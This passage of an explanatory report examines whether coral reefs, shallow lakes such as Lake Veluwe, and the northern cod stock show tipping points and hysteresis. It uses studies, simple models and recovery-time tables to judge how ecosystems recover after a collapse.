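The five conditions together classified reefs correctly 97 per cent of the time. One of them, the number of young corals, was counted in 2011, so an agent in 1997 could not have used it, and it might partly be a result of the recovery. But the agent would not have needed it, because complexity and depth alone classified reefs correctly 98 per cent of the time. Predicting that every reef would recover would have been right for 57 per cent of them.

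Graham and colleagues obtained these percentages by repeatedly leaving out one reef, fitting the model to the other 20 and predicting the outcome of the one left out. This is a fair check of whether the model works on reefs it was not fitted to, but it is not a forecast. Although the measurements predate the heatwave, the weights on them came from reefs whose outcomes were already known, and nobody had that information in 1997. The reefs were also partly clustered, so some predictions may have been easier because the model had been fitted to a neighbouring reef with the same outcome.

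Reefs in four other countries provide a harder test. Graham and colleagues found seven pairs of similar reefs there, in which one reef had recovered and the other had become overgrown. In six of the seven pairs, the more complex reef had recovered. If complexity made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur about 6 per cent of the time, so the evidence is encouraging but not conclusive.

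Reefs inside marine reserves, where fishing was banned, were no more likely to recover than other reefs. The two best predictors of recovery were depth and structural complexity. Managers can't change a reef's depth, and they can mostly only protect the complexity it already has, for example from damaging fishing gear. These predictors are therefore more useful for deciding which reefs to protect or put at risk than for repairing a reef after it is damaged.

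Graham, Wilson and colleagues had predicted that after another heatwave the overgrown reefs would stay overgrown and some of the recovered ones would become overgrown too. They tested this after a second heatwave in 2016 by following 17 reefs until 2022, and reported the results in *Increased resilience and a regime shift reversal through repeat mass coral bleaching* (2024). All 11 reefs that had recovered from the first heatwave were recovering again, and faster. Five of the six overgrown reefs stayed overgrown, but on the sixth the seaweed had vanished and coral cover had reached 17 per cent.

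A prediction that each reef would do what it did last time would have been right for 16 of the 17. The more pessimistic forecast failed because it left out what had changed since 1998. There were more plant-eating fish, and probably more surviving adult corals to supply larvae. The corals may also have become more tolerant of heat.

The reef that returned to coral had been overgrown with seaweed for 16 years. It would have been wrong to call the change irreversible based on that record, although coral had already begun to increase there by 2014. Graham and colleagues suggest that the heat may have killed the seaweed and opened up space, much as the divers did on Moorea.

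Some of the earlier forecasts cannot be checked yet. *Drivers and predictions of coral reef carbonate budget trajectories* estimated which Seychelles reefs would be building up faster than they eroded in 2030, assuming the 2016 heatwave was about as severe as the 1998 one.

### Heat that a reef manager cannot withdraw

Reef managers can restrict fishing or treat sewage, but they cannot cool the ocean. Scientists measure heat stress in degree heating weeks, which combine how far and how long the water stays above its usual summer maximum. Graham and colleagues write that significant bleaching becomes likely at 4 °C-weeks, and they associate 8 °C-weeks with coral death.

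Those thresholds are inexact because heat measurements differ between satellite products. For 1998 in Seychelles, one older product gives 14 °C-weeks and newer ones give between 2 and 6. If the newer figures are right, the heatwave that killed over 90 per cent of the coral did not reach the level associated with death. A heatwave in 2010 measured 4.8 to 6.2 °C-weeks and killed very little coral.

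When heatwaves keep returning, recovery depends on the time between them. Coral cover on the recovering Seychelles reefs fell from 27 per cent in 2014 to 8 per cent in 2017, then rose to 15 per cent by 2022. If it kept growing at the same proportional rate, it would take nearly ten years to get from 8 back to 27 per cent. If heatwaves came every six years and each did the same proportional damage, coral cover before each one would be 27, 17, 11 and then 7 per cent. The reef would lose most of its coral even though it started to recover every time and had no second stable state. Ten years is optimistic because growth would slow near full cover, but greater heat tolerance would shorten the interval a reef needs.

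In the *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, Lenton and colleagues estimate that warm-water reefs have a tipping point at about 1.2 °C of global warming (range 1.0 to 1.5 °C). Warming had already reached about 1.4 °C. They consider it virtually certain that reefs will tip even if warming stabilises at 1.5 °C, because that is the top of their range. On this estimate, keeping reefs at any meaningful scale would require cooling the planet, which no reef manager or single government could do.

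The reef ecologist Peter Mumby accepted that reefs were declining but objected that corals may adapt and that some reefs could remain viable at 2 °C of warming. The second Seychelles recovery partly supports him, but it covers only six years in one group of islands. A single global temperature also averages over reefs that differ as much as Moorea's lagoon and fore reef. Temperature rises gradually, whereas *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026) concludes that sudden events such as bleaching, storms and disease cause most documented reef shifts. The estimate is better read as the warming at which damaging heatwaves come too often for most reefs than as the point at which each reef changes state.

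The US agency NOAA calculated that heat strong enough to cause bleaching reached about 84 per cent of the world's reef area between January 2023 and September 2025. The Australian Institute of Marine Science reported in August 2025 that coral cover had fallen within a year from 39.8 to 30.0 per cent on the northern Great Barrier Reef and from 38.9 to 26.9 per cent on the southern part.

These surveys came too soon to show how many reefs have tipped. After 1998, even the Seychelles reefs that eventually recovered gained little coral for seven to ten years. A manager surveying them in 2003 would have had trouble telling them from the nine that did not recover.

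## Compare decline and recovery in long lake records

Some lakes have records that cover both a collapse and a clean-up. Scientists can plot the state of such a lake against the driver, with one point for each year, and join the points in order. The line retraces itself if the lake recovers along the path by which it declined, and forms a loop if the lake recovers only at a lower level of the driver. The width of the loop at a given state is the difference between the driver levels at which the lake passed through that state during decline and during recovery. In the lake model with b = 0.8, the gap between the collapse and recovery loads is 0.366.

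### Gaps without hysteresis

A slow response also produces a loop. Suppose plant cover always matches the phosphorus level of τ years earlier, and phosphorus rises by v each year and later falls at the same rate. The gap is then

2vτ

If a lake responds to phosphorus with a five-year lag, and phosphorus changes by 0.01 milligrams per litre each year, the gap between the decline and recovery curves is 0.10 milligrams per litre. The gap would be half as wide if phosphorus changed half as fast, and it would close if phosphorus stayed constant for five years. True hysteresis leaves a gap however slowly phosphorus changes. Years in which phosphorus barely changes are therefore the most informative for distinguishing hysteresis from a lag.

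Other conditions can change in the decades between a collapse and a recovery. In Lake Võrtsjärv, Estonia, algae increased even though less phosphorus was entering the lake, and *Lake responses to reduced nutrient loading* (Jeppesen, Søndergaard and colleagues) attributes the increase to a warmer climate. According to *Lake ecosystem tipping points and climate feedbacks* (Hessen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024), warming can speed up the release of phosphorus from mud and probably lowers the nutrient level at which a shallow lake tips. Managers may also have changed the fish stock. A record in which the driver rises and falls several times would help separate these causes, but few such records exist. *Reduced precipitation can induce ecosystem regime shifts in lakes* (2024) concludes that even a test at Spain's Lake Sanabria, where the driver is rainfall, would need a longer record.

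The gap between decline and recovery also depends on which driver is plotted. If the graph shows the phosphorus load entering the lake, a delay caused by phosphorus in the mud widens the gap. Plotting phosphorus in the water instead removes that delay, so the graph shows only how plants, algae and light respond to phosphorus.

### Lake Veluwe

Dutch engineers created Lake Veluwe in 1957 when they reclaimed land from Lake IJsselmeer. It covers about 30 square kilometres and is 1.5 metres deep on average. In *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues analysed more than 30 years of the lake's records, treating phosphorus in the water as the driver of change.

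At first the lake was clear to the bottom, with meadows of stoneworts, large algae that grow like rooted plants. Sewage works and farm streams then added phosphorus. In 1969 stoneworts still covered a considerable area, although summer phosphorus already exceeded 0.20 milligrams per litre. They disappeared soon afterwards, and dense blooms of cyanobacteria (blue-green algae) took over.

In 1979 managers cut the phosphorus load from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1. They also began flushing the lake each winter with low-phosphorus water. Phosphorus and algae soon fell to about a quarter of their peak levels, but the water stayed turbid. The first stoneworts returned around 1990, after phosphorus had dropped below 0.10 milligrams per litre. The whole lake was clear from 1996, 17 years after the cut.

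| | Turbid, 1971–85 | Partly clear, 1986–95 | Clear, from 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus (mg per litre) | above 0.10 | 0.06–0.10 | 0.04–0.06 |
| Chlorophyll, a measure of algae (µg per litre) | above 50 | 10–50 | below 10 |
| Transparency (metres) | below 0.4 | 0.4–1.0 | above 1.0 |
| Stoneworts | none | returning | over 30 per cent of the lake |
| Zebra mussels (per square metre) | none | increasing | over 300 |

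Ibelings and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to fine mud in the water. Wind stirred it up, as did bream feeding on the lake bed. After 1979, mud and other suspended matter blocked more than four times as much light as algae did. A run of severe winters in the mid-1980s then helped end the cyanobacteria's dominance, and stoneworts recolonised the shallowest areas. For several years the water was clear above the stoneworts and turbid elsewhere.

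Commercial fishing removed about 30 kilograms of bream per hectare each year from 1993 to 1998, which reduced the stock from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare. Stoneworts spread into deeper water, and zebra mussels, which filter algae, returned. The mussels became abundant only after stoneworts covered about 30 per cent of the lake, so they probably helped to keep the water clear but did not cause the initial clearing.

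The loop is real in that, at a given phosphorus level, the lake was clearer before 1979 than afterwards, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The loop's width is less certain because nobody measured stoneworts or phosphorus in the lake in the mid-1960s. Ibelings and colleagues estimated stonewort cover from counts of plant-eating birds, and phosphorus in 1967 from another measure of pollution. By their estimates, cover fell from 60 per cent in the early 1960s to 10 per cent by 1967, when phosphorus was about 0.17. If the gap is measured from 1967, it is about 0.07 instead of 0.10, and it could be narrower still because most of the decline came earlier.

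The recovery is also hard to interpret because phosphorus kept falling while the lake cleared. Nitrogen fell too, from over 6 milligrams per litre in 1977 to below about 1.2 in 1996 and 1997, when stoneworts spread fastest. Managers were also removing bream in the same years, so the record cannot show which of these changes were necessary for the recovery. Ibelings and colleagues acknowledge that field data alone cannot prove the cause.

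The patches of clear and turbid water are better evidence for two states because they lasted for years in the same lake, and the clear patches recovered quickly after a storm. But the clear patches were in the shallowest water, where more light reaches the bottom, so conditions differed between the clear and turbid patches.

### How stored phosphorus delays recovery

Phosphorus levels took 10 to 15 years to stabilise in most of the 35 European and North American lakes that Jeppesen and colleagues reviewed. Flushing alone would usually take far less time. In a well-mixed lake, it removes 95 per cent of the excess phosphorus from the water in about three retention times, where the retention time is how long water stays in the lake on average. For Lake Veluwe, three retention times are about five months.

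Nitrogen levels typically stabilized within five years, because bacteria turn surplus nitrogen into gas that escapes into the air, so little builds up in the mud.

The review also compared each lake with a standard equation for the phosphorus level that its inflow should eventually produce:

P = P_in/(1 + √t)

P_in is the average phosphorus concentration in the inflow, and t is the retention time in years. Lake phosphorus was typically above the predicted level for the first five to ten years after phosphorus inputs were cut, but was close to it after 10 to 15 years. A slowly draining store of phosphorus would produce this pattern. If recycling had held these lakes in a second stable state, their phosphorus should have stayed above the predicted level.

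A simple model shows how a lake with only one stable state can recover this slowly. Let M be the phosphorus stored in the mud:

dP/dt = L − 2P + 0.1M

dM/dt = P − 0.2M

Each year, phosphorus leaves the water at a rate of 2P, half through the outlet and half into the mud. A tenth of the phosphorus stored in the mud returns to the water each year, and another tenth is buried permanently. Release from the mud is always proportional to the amount stored there, unlike the recycling term in the earlier lake model, so the lake has exactly one steady phosphorus level for each load L, P = L/1.5.

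Suppose the load has been 1.5 for a long time and the manager cuts it by 80 per cent, as Ely did, to 0.3. Phosphorus will eventually fall from 1.00 to 0.20.

| Years after the cut | Phosphorus in the water |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.21 |

After five years, phosphorus is still 56 per cent above the level that this load will eventually produce. A graph of phosphorus against load would show a gap, but the manager only has to wait for it to close.

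Plants can lag behind for other reasons. In several of the 35 lakes, the water became clearer but plants did not increase, perhaps because there were too few seeds or because birds ate the young plants. For eight lakes, the scientists who supplied the data also reported whether plants had followed a different path during recovery than during decline. They answered yes for four lakes and no for the other four.

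Lake Veluwe was one of the four lakes for which the answer was no, even though Eddy Lammens and Rob Portielje, who co-wrote the review, were among the scientists who later reported hysteresis there. The questionnaire does not include a reason for the answer, but the disagreement shows how much the verdict on a single lake can depend on what people compare.

In the review, fish communities often changed substantially within 10 to 15 years of a cut in nutrients, even where nobody removed fish. Bream fishing at Lake Veluwe may therefore have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway.

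### Testing 902 lakes for two states

If lakes commonly have two stable states, lakes with similar nutrient levels should fall into two groups, one with few algae and one with many. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States, using 2,986 summer averages of phosphorus, nitrogen and chlorophyll.

Weather and fish numbers vary from year to year, which scatters the points and can hide two clusters or create false ones. The team therefore compared single years with averages over up to five years. Averaging should sharpen the clusters if lakes stay in one of two states for years at a time, but bring the points closer to a single line if lakes have only one state.

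The team simulated both cases and then applied three tests to the real lakes:

- whether nutrients predicted chlorophyll better as the averages covered more years
- whether the errors of those predictions formed two groups
- whether the chlorophyll levels themselves had two peaks

All three results matched the simulations with one state. Nutrients explained more than 80 per cent of the variation in five-year averages, and neither the errors nor the chlorophyll levels formed two groups.

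This is good evidence that two widely separated levels of algae are not the usual pattern in shallow lakes, but weaker evidence against that pattern in a minority of them. Only 99 lakes had enough data for a five-year average, and only 27 of those had moderate nutrient levels, where two states are most likely. The team found no second cluster among the 27 either, but noted that the larger errors made conclusions harder to draw.

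The simulated clear and turbid lakes also differed widely in chlorophyll. At a nitrogen level of 1 milligram per litre, the clear lakes had 40 micrograms of chlorophyll per litre and the turbid ones had 170. In the main simulation, a third of the lakes were always clear, a third were always turbid and a third switched between the two. A smaller difference, or a difference in only a few lakes, would be harder to detect.

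Chlorophyll is also an incomplete measure of recovery. At Lake Veluwe it fell promptly with phosphorus in 1979, but mud kept the water turbid and stoneworts did not return for another decade. A graph of chlorophyll against phosphorus would not have shown most of that delay.

The test is also poorly suited to detecting the kind of hysteresis in the one-equation lake model, where the two states under the same phosphorus load differ in phosphorus concentration. If algae follow phosphorus, both states lie on the same line relating chlorophyll to phosphorus. Only the search for two peaks in chlorophyll could have detected such lakes, and differences in load between lakes would blur the peaks. The 902 lakes therefore provide more evidence against two states maintained by plants and fish than against two maintained by phosphorus recycling from the mud.

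Davidson and colleagues also question the evidence from fish removal. Some lakes cleared dramatically after managers removed fish, and ecologists had cited them as examples of a switch between stable states. But where nutrients stayed high, the lakes typically became turbid again within five to ten years, whereas a stable clear state should have lasted.

At a 2023 conference, Davidson and Sayer presented sediment records from three shallow lakes. The lakes' biology had changed gradually for decades before the underwater plants were lost, with no clear sign of a sudden shift. The records cover a much longer period of decline than monitoring does, but recovery could still follow a different path from a gradual decline.

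### How many published cases hold up

In *Regime shifts, thresholds and multiple stable states in freshwater ecosystems*, Capon, Lynch and colleagues (2015) reviewed 135 published papers on fresh water that used terms such as "regime shift", "threshold" or "sudden". These search terms favoured papers that reported abrupt change, yet only 50 of the papers claimed to have real-world evidence of it.

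Of those, 27 met the reviewers' basic standards, which excluded short experiments and comparisons of different places at one time. Nineteen of the 27 reported non-linear change. Ten of these described possible hysteresis and two described irreversible change.

Only five of the 19 papers include observations from after the pressure had eased. At least half of the ten papers on possible hysteresis therefore lack the recovery data needed to measure a gap between decline and recovery. The counts are low partly because the standards are strict, and few monitoring programmes last long enough to meet them. The count is also incomplete, because the 50 do not include the 2007 Lake Veluwe study.

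Capon and colleagues found the best evidence in shallow temperate lakes, but many of those lakes changed state too often to count as stable. In one study of the Boreal Plain in western Canada, most lakes switched between clear and turbid in successive years because harsh winters reset their plants and animals.

*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023) reached a similar conclusion from nine long lake records. Many shifts that ecologists had accepted as regime shifts did not meet the criteria for a tipping point.

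### The case for keeping the theory

Hessen and colleagues accept that tipping points are difficult to detect but cite studies that have reported them, particularly in small shallow lakes. They argue that ecologists understand the feedbacks well and that models and experiments support them. This rebuts the claim that the theory has no basis, but it does not show how many lakes have feedbacks strong enough to produce two states. They also advise caution with the word "stable", because a lake's alternative states may change over long periods.

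Dearing, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling global tipping point theories*, suggest that both sides may be right about different systems. Feedback can affect all of a well-mixed system at once, so it changes abruptly and with strong hysteresis. In a patchy system, each patch changes separately, so the whole changes in steps and hysteresis is weak. They support this with experiments on magnets, in which either small regions flip one by one or the whole material flips together.

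Magnets are weak evidence about lakes, but the distinction fits Lake Veluwe, which cleared in patches. It could also explain why a lake-wide average would change gradually even if each patch has two states.

*Abrupt changes in algal biomass of thousands of US lakes* (2025) reports abrupt changes in 66 per cent of 24,452 lakes. Some were temporary, and an abrupt change can be fully reversible, so we can infer little from this figure about how many lakes have hysteresis.

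### Looking for thresholds in 4,601 responses

In 2020 another group of ecologists looked for thresholds across many kinds of ecosystem. They pooled 36 meta-analyses, each combining the results of many earlier studies, for a total of 4,601 measured responses to pressures such as fertiliser, warming and fishing.

In 23 of the 36, the response changed as the pressure grew. The spread of responses widened in a way consistent with a threshold in only three, and the responses did not form two clusters in any of them. The group concluded that policymakers should not expect to find thresholds they can use to set safe limits.

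Critics replied in 2021 that pooling data can hide real thresholds. Suppose ten lakes each collapse suddenly, the first at a load of 0.1, the second at 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. The share of collapsed lakes then rises steadily with the load, although each lake collapsed suddenly. The group's simulations support the objection, because even moderate random variation hid thresholds that the group had built into the data. The critics also argued that knowing a threshold may exist can make people more careful, even if nobody can locate it.

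The synthesis therefore shows that pooled data rarely reveal thresholds, but not that thresholds are rare. It provides even less evidence about hysteresis, because experiments that compare disturbed plots with undisturbed ones do not measure what happens as the pressure is reduced. Even under the weakest pressures, however, some ecosystems changed more than fivefold, so an agent cannot assume that a small step will have a small effect.

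### A starting probability for a new lake

None of these studies gives a probability that an unstudied lake will show hysteresis, but their counts allow a rough estimate. In four of the eight lakes in Jeppesen and colleagues' questionnaire, plants followed a different path in recovery than in decline. That share probably overstates how common hysteresis is, because a delay alone could produce the difference. In Capon and colleagues' review, at most five of the 27 acceptable papers, or 19 per cent, reported both possible hysteresis and a return path. The search favoured such cases, but the strict standards excluded some of them. Data from the 902 lakes suggest that lakes do not usually have two states.

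An agent could defend a starting probability of about 20 per cent for a shallow lake in a temperate climate, if it also checked whether its decision would change at any probability between 5 and 40 per cent. This is a judgement, not a measured frequency. There is too little evidence to support even that range for rivers and tropical lakes.

The agent should also estimate how long recovery would take without hysteresis, because a long delay can do nearly as much harm as a permanent loss. Suppose clear water is worth the same amount every year. The table shows the value lost if it disappears temporarily, as a share of the value lost if it never returns.

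| Time until the water clears | Discount rate of 2 per cent | Discount rate of 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 15 years | 26 per cent | 52 per cent |
| 17 years, as at Lake Veluwe | 29 per cent | 56 per cent |

If a lake has a 20 per cent chance of never clearing and otherwise takes 15 years to clear, the permanent loss and the delay contribute about equally to the expected loss at a discount rate of 2 per cent. At 5 per cent, the delay contributes twice as much as the permanent loss. An agent that asked only whether the lake had hysteresis would leave out at least half of the expected loss. For a council that plans only 15 years ahead, the two outcomes are equally bad.

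After a collapse, the agent still needs to work out whether stored phosphorus or something else is delaying recovery. If phosphorus in the water is still falling toward the level expected from the load, waiting may be enough. If it has settled at that level and the water is still turbid, stored phosphorus no longer explains the delay, and removing bottom-feeding fish or cutting nutrients further would be a reasonable next step.

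In the mid-1960s, before Lake Veluwe collapsed, its managers had no record of how the lake recovers, and regular phosphorus measurements did not begin there until 1969. By 2005, records from 35 recovering lakes were available. These would have given the managers a fairly good estimate of how long phosphorus would take to fall after inputs were cut, but only a rough estimate of the chance of hysteresis.

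## Estimate recovery time after a fishery collapses

A government can reduce fishing faster than a council can remove phosphorus from a lake, because it can order boats to stay in port. In July 1992 Canada closed its fishery for northern cod, the Atlantic cod off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. *In cod we trust* (Forward, 2026) puts the job losses at around 30,000, the largest layoff in Canadian history. The government planned to reopen the fishery after two years, but the closure lasted 32.

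### What managers knew before the closure

Northern cod had already declined and recovered once. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, and the spawning stock (the total weight of fish old enough to breed) shrank until the late 1970s. Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 nautical miles in 1977, and the stock grew through the 1980s. A manager who relied on that record would have expected another recovery within about ten years.

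Government scientists estimated the stock each year from research surveys and from the catch rates of commercial trawlers. Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse*, warned that commercial catch rates can lead to serious overestimates. Trawler crews look for dense shoals, and they can go on finding them while the stock as a whole shrinks. A common way to describe this is

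catch rate = qN^β

N is the number of fish, q is the efficiency of the gear, and β is below 1 if catch rates fall more slowly than the stock. If β is 0.5 and the stock falls by 75 per cent in eight years, the catch rate falls by only half. If better gear also raises q by 5 per cent a year, the catch rate falls by only 26 per cent.

In early 1989 the scientists sharply lowered their estimate of the stock and advised a catch of about 125,000 tonnes for that year. The government allowed 235,000 tonnes, down from 266,000 in 1988. Managers therefore knew three years before the closure that they had been overestimating the stock. Anyone forecasting a recovery in 1990 would have had to start from an uncertain estimate of the stock's size.

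Hutchings and Myers (1994) blamed overfishing for the collapse and rejected environmental change as the cause. Fisheries and Oceans Canada, which manages the fishery, now attributes more of the collapse to deaths from causes other than fishing. In *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), it estimates that natural mortality, M, rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94. The share of fish that die in a year at rate M is 1 − e^−M, so at the peak 92 per cent of cod aged five or over were dying each year from these other causes.

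The department accepts in *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) that some of those deaths may have been unreported catches. Either way, the peak came after 1990, so a forecaster in 1990 could not have measured it.

### Thirty-two years instead of two

The cod stock fell by more than 90 per cent in the early 1990s and reached its lowest level in 1995. It grew mainly between 2010 and 2016. Small inshore boats caught some cod in most years of the closure, but since 2004 fishing has killed less than 5 per cent of the older fish each year.

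The commercial fishery reopened in 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes. The quota rose to 38,000 tonnes in 2025 and to 59,000 in June 2026, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*. By then the department had classified the stock as healthy.

The department compares the stock with B_MSY, the spawning stock that would support the largest catch that fishers could take indefinitely. A stock below the limit of 40 per cent of B_MSY is in the critical zone, where the department considers it to be suffering serious harm. A stock at 80 per cent or more is in the healthy zone, and one between the two levels is in the cautious zone. Harvest control rules, a kind of safety limit, often use such boundaries. The table gives the return time for four possible targets. The tonnages in all but the last row are calculated from the department's 2026 figures.

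| Target | Spawning stock needed | Year reached | Years after the closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of the critical zone, as redefined in 2023 | 238,000 tonnes | 2016 | 24 |
| Healthy zone | 475,000 tonnes | 2026 (70 per cent probability) | 34 |
| B_MSY | 594,000 tonnes | not yet | over 34 |
| Average of the 1980s, the limit until 2023 | about 790,000 tonnes | not yet | over 34 |

### More cod or a lower limit

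Until October 2023, the limit was the average spawning stock of the 1980s, the last period in which the stock had produced fairly large numbers of young. That month, the department's scientists extended their model of the stock back to 1954 and replaced this limit with 40 per cent of B_MSY. The last column below shows the limit, calculated by dividing the estimated stock by its ratio to the limit.

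| Estimate | Spawning stock (tonnes) | Ratio to the limit | Implied limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, old model and limit | 411,000 | 0.52 | 790,000 |
| 2021, as revised in 2023 | 368,000 | 1.16 | 317,000 |
| 2024 | 342,000 | 1.24 | 276,000 |
| 2025 | 524,000 | 2.02 | 259,000 |
| 2026 | 542,000 | 2.28 | 238,000 |

The first two rows describe the same fish in the same year. The stock left the critical zone even though the new estimate was slightly lower than the old one. Fisheries and Oceans Canada attributes the change to the lowered limit, "not an increase in the quantity of cod". This revision led to the reopening in 2024.

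In *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024), the department describes the old limit as roughly 40 per cent higher than the new one, but its ratios make the old limit about 2.5 times as high. The department may have meant that the new limit is 40 per cent of the old one.

The ratio rose 4.4-fold from the first row to the last because the estimated stock grew by a factor of 1.3 and the limit fell by a factor of 3.3. On a logarithmic scale, the lower limit accounts for about four fifths of the increase. The 2026 stock would be at about 69 per cent of the old limit, still in the critical zone.

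Oceana Canada therefore argues in *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) that the healthy label does not reflect a meaningful increase in cod. This is right about 2023 but less clearly right about 2026. The next table compares estimates for each year, in thousands of tonnes, from successive assessments, including *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025).

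| Year | 2024 assessment | 2025 assessment | 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 462 | 541 | 284 |
| 2023 | 425 | 496 | 291 |
| 2024 | 342 | 444 | 338 |
| 2025 | – | 524 | 449 |
| 2026 | – | – | 542 |

The stock shrinks in the first column of estimates, ends roughly where it started in the second, and nearly doubles over four years in the third. The 95 per cent confidence intervals of the last two estimates for 2022 do not overlap.

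The main reason is probably a change in the tag data. Scientists tag cod and ask fishers to return the tags. Catches rose after 2020 but tag returns did not, so the model estimated that fishing was removing a small share of a large stock. Fishers might instead have stopped returning tags. For the 2026 assessment, the scientists left out all tag data from 2020 onwards, which made the model more stable, but they still do not know why returns were low.

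The figure of 91 per cent is unreliable, but the stock has probably grown since 2022. The cod are in better condition than before 2020, and research surveys find more bottom-living fish in the region than at almost any time since the collapse.

The healthy boundary is also partly a choice. Oceans North points out in *New DFO definitions don't mean Northern cod population is healthy* (2025) that scientists set the limit, whereas fisheries managers set the healthy boundary and can consider the industry's needs.

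The 2026 quota is expected to raise total removals by about 55 per cent, to roughly 66,000 tonnes. For removals of 64,000 tonnes, the department calculated a 44 per cent chance that the stock would be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, and a 5 per cent chance that it would be in the critical zone. Oceans North (2026) recommended keeping removals at 42,867 tonnes, for which those chances are 36 and 3 per cent.

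Forecasts for this stock have a poor record even over a few years. In 2024 the department gave a 62 per cent chance that the stock would shrink by 2027 even if all fishing stopped. According to its 2026 figures, the stock instead grew by 60 per cent in two years while reported catches nearly doubled. This growth does not prove the 62 per cent estimate wrong. The department's 95 per cent interval for 2027 was likely to contain the outcome because it was so wide, running from 0.3 times the limit, a deep collapse, to 3.8 times the limit, a healthy stock.

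### The neighbouring stocks

Cod off Newfoundland's south coast, in area 3Ps, seemed to recover much sooner. The government closed that fishery in August 1993 and reopened it in May 1997. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Subdivision 3Ps Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2025* (2026), the spawning stock was below its limit from 1991 to 1994 and then rose above it. After the reopening, fishing mortality jumped from under 0.02 to 0.3, or about 26 per cent of the fish each year. By 1999 the stock was shrinking, and it has been in the critical zone since 2000.

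Fishing mortality in 3Ps has been between 0.02 and 0.04 since 2020, similar to the rate for northern cod, but the stock has not recovered. The department estimated the stock at 26,700 tonnes for 2026, 40 per cent of its limit, and thought this estimate was probably too high. Cod aged six or over weigh 57 per cent less than fish of the same age did in the mid-1980s.

In November 2026 the department said that preliminary data put the stock at its lowest level in history (Ardis 2026, *South Coast Cod Stock Deep in Critical Zone*). The record low is provisional because the main figure, for spawning stock, was not available for 2026 (Fagan 2026, *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History*), but the stock has clearly not recovered.

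Cod in the Gulf of St Lawrence have also failed to recover. The northern Gulf stock has been in the critical zone since 1990 and was at 30 per cent of its limit in 2025, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026). In the southern Gulf, the government closed the fishery in 1993, but adult cod kept dying at a high rate even though there was very little fishing. Swain and Chouinard (2008) projected that the southern stock would disappear within decades, even without fishing, unless conditions improved.

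These comparisons need some care because the limits are defined differently. The 3Ps limit is the stock size below which scientists have seen only small numbers of young fish, a definition closer to that of the old northern cod limit than the new one. But even against the old limit, northern cod would be at 69 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for 3Ps.

### What can hold a stock down

Extra natural deaths have the same effect as fishing that nobody can stop. Let B be the stock as a share of its unfished size, and let h be the extra natural mortality after a collapse:

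dB/dt = 0.43B(1 − B) − hB

Suppose a stock has fallen to a tenth of its unfished size and all fishing stops. The growth rate of 0.43 is typical of overfished stocks, and B_MSY in this model is half the unfished stock when h is zero.

| Extra natural mortality h | Years until the stock reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 18 |
| 0.3 | never |

Natural mortality in northern cod has averaged 0.47 since 1995 but has ranged from 0.22 to 0.88, so differences of this size are realistic. This model has no second stable state, so the stock would recover once the extra deaths stopped, but closing the fishery would not stop them. An agent trained on a simulated fishery with fixed natural mortality would not learn that extra natural deaths can prevent recovery after a fishery closes.

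The same model shows a problem with limits based on B_MSY. Recalculating B_MSY with h = 0.2 lowers it from 0.50 to 0.27. A stock that stays at 0.25 then rises from 50 to 93 per cent of B_MSY, and moves from the cautious zone to the healthy zone, only because more fish are dying. The department reduces this effect by averaging mortality over the whole period since 1954, but it acknowledges that its estimates of status have tended to improve more than the amount of cod alone would justify.

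Regular (2025), a scientist at the department, argued against the new kind of limit partly for this reason in *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model*. Under different assumptions about natural mortality, 40 per cent of B_MSY varied by about 260,000 tonnes, while a limit based on the number of young fish varied by only 48,000 tonnes. Regular recommended keeping the limit based on young fish.

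**Loss of capelin.** Northern cod depend on capelin, a small fish, for food. The capelin stock collapsed in 1991, just before the surge in cod deaths, and in 2024 it was still at about 10 per cent of its earlier level. The department attributes most natural mortality in northern cod since 2010 to a shortage of capelin, and a separate model based on the cod's energy needs gives consistent results. This shortage is the best-supported explanation for the slow recovery, although it does not by itself account for the full size of the surge.

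**Predation by seals.** If seals keep eating about the same number of cod as the stock shrinks, they take a larger share of it. Researchers identify grey seals as the main cause of high mortality among adult cod in the southern Gulf. For northern cod, the department found that harp seals did not have a major influence on the total weight of the stock. Harp seals may kill many young cod, but the department's scientists could not separate that effect from the effects of changes in climate.

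**Temperature.** The collapse of northern cod coincided with the coldest period in seven decades. A warm phase that began around 2020 has been good for the plankton that support the food web, and probably for the cod. On the south coast, where the water was already warmer, the department expects further warming to reduce cod productivity. An agent that learned the effect of warming from one of these stocks would probably predict the wrong effect for the other.

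**Evolution.** Heavy fishing can favour cod that breed when young and small, and northern cod began to mature earlier. If this change is genetic, it could take a long time to reverse. A 2021 study of cod genomes, cited by Regular, found no such genetic change over decades of fishing, so the earlier maturity is probably reversible.

**Poor breeding at low numbers.** Fish may produce fewer surviving young per adult when adults are scarce, for instance because they have trouble finding mates. Biologists call this depensation or an Allee effect. Unlike the other mechanisms, it can by itself produce two stable states. Consider a stock S with

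dS/dt = S²/(0.25 + S²) − MS

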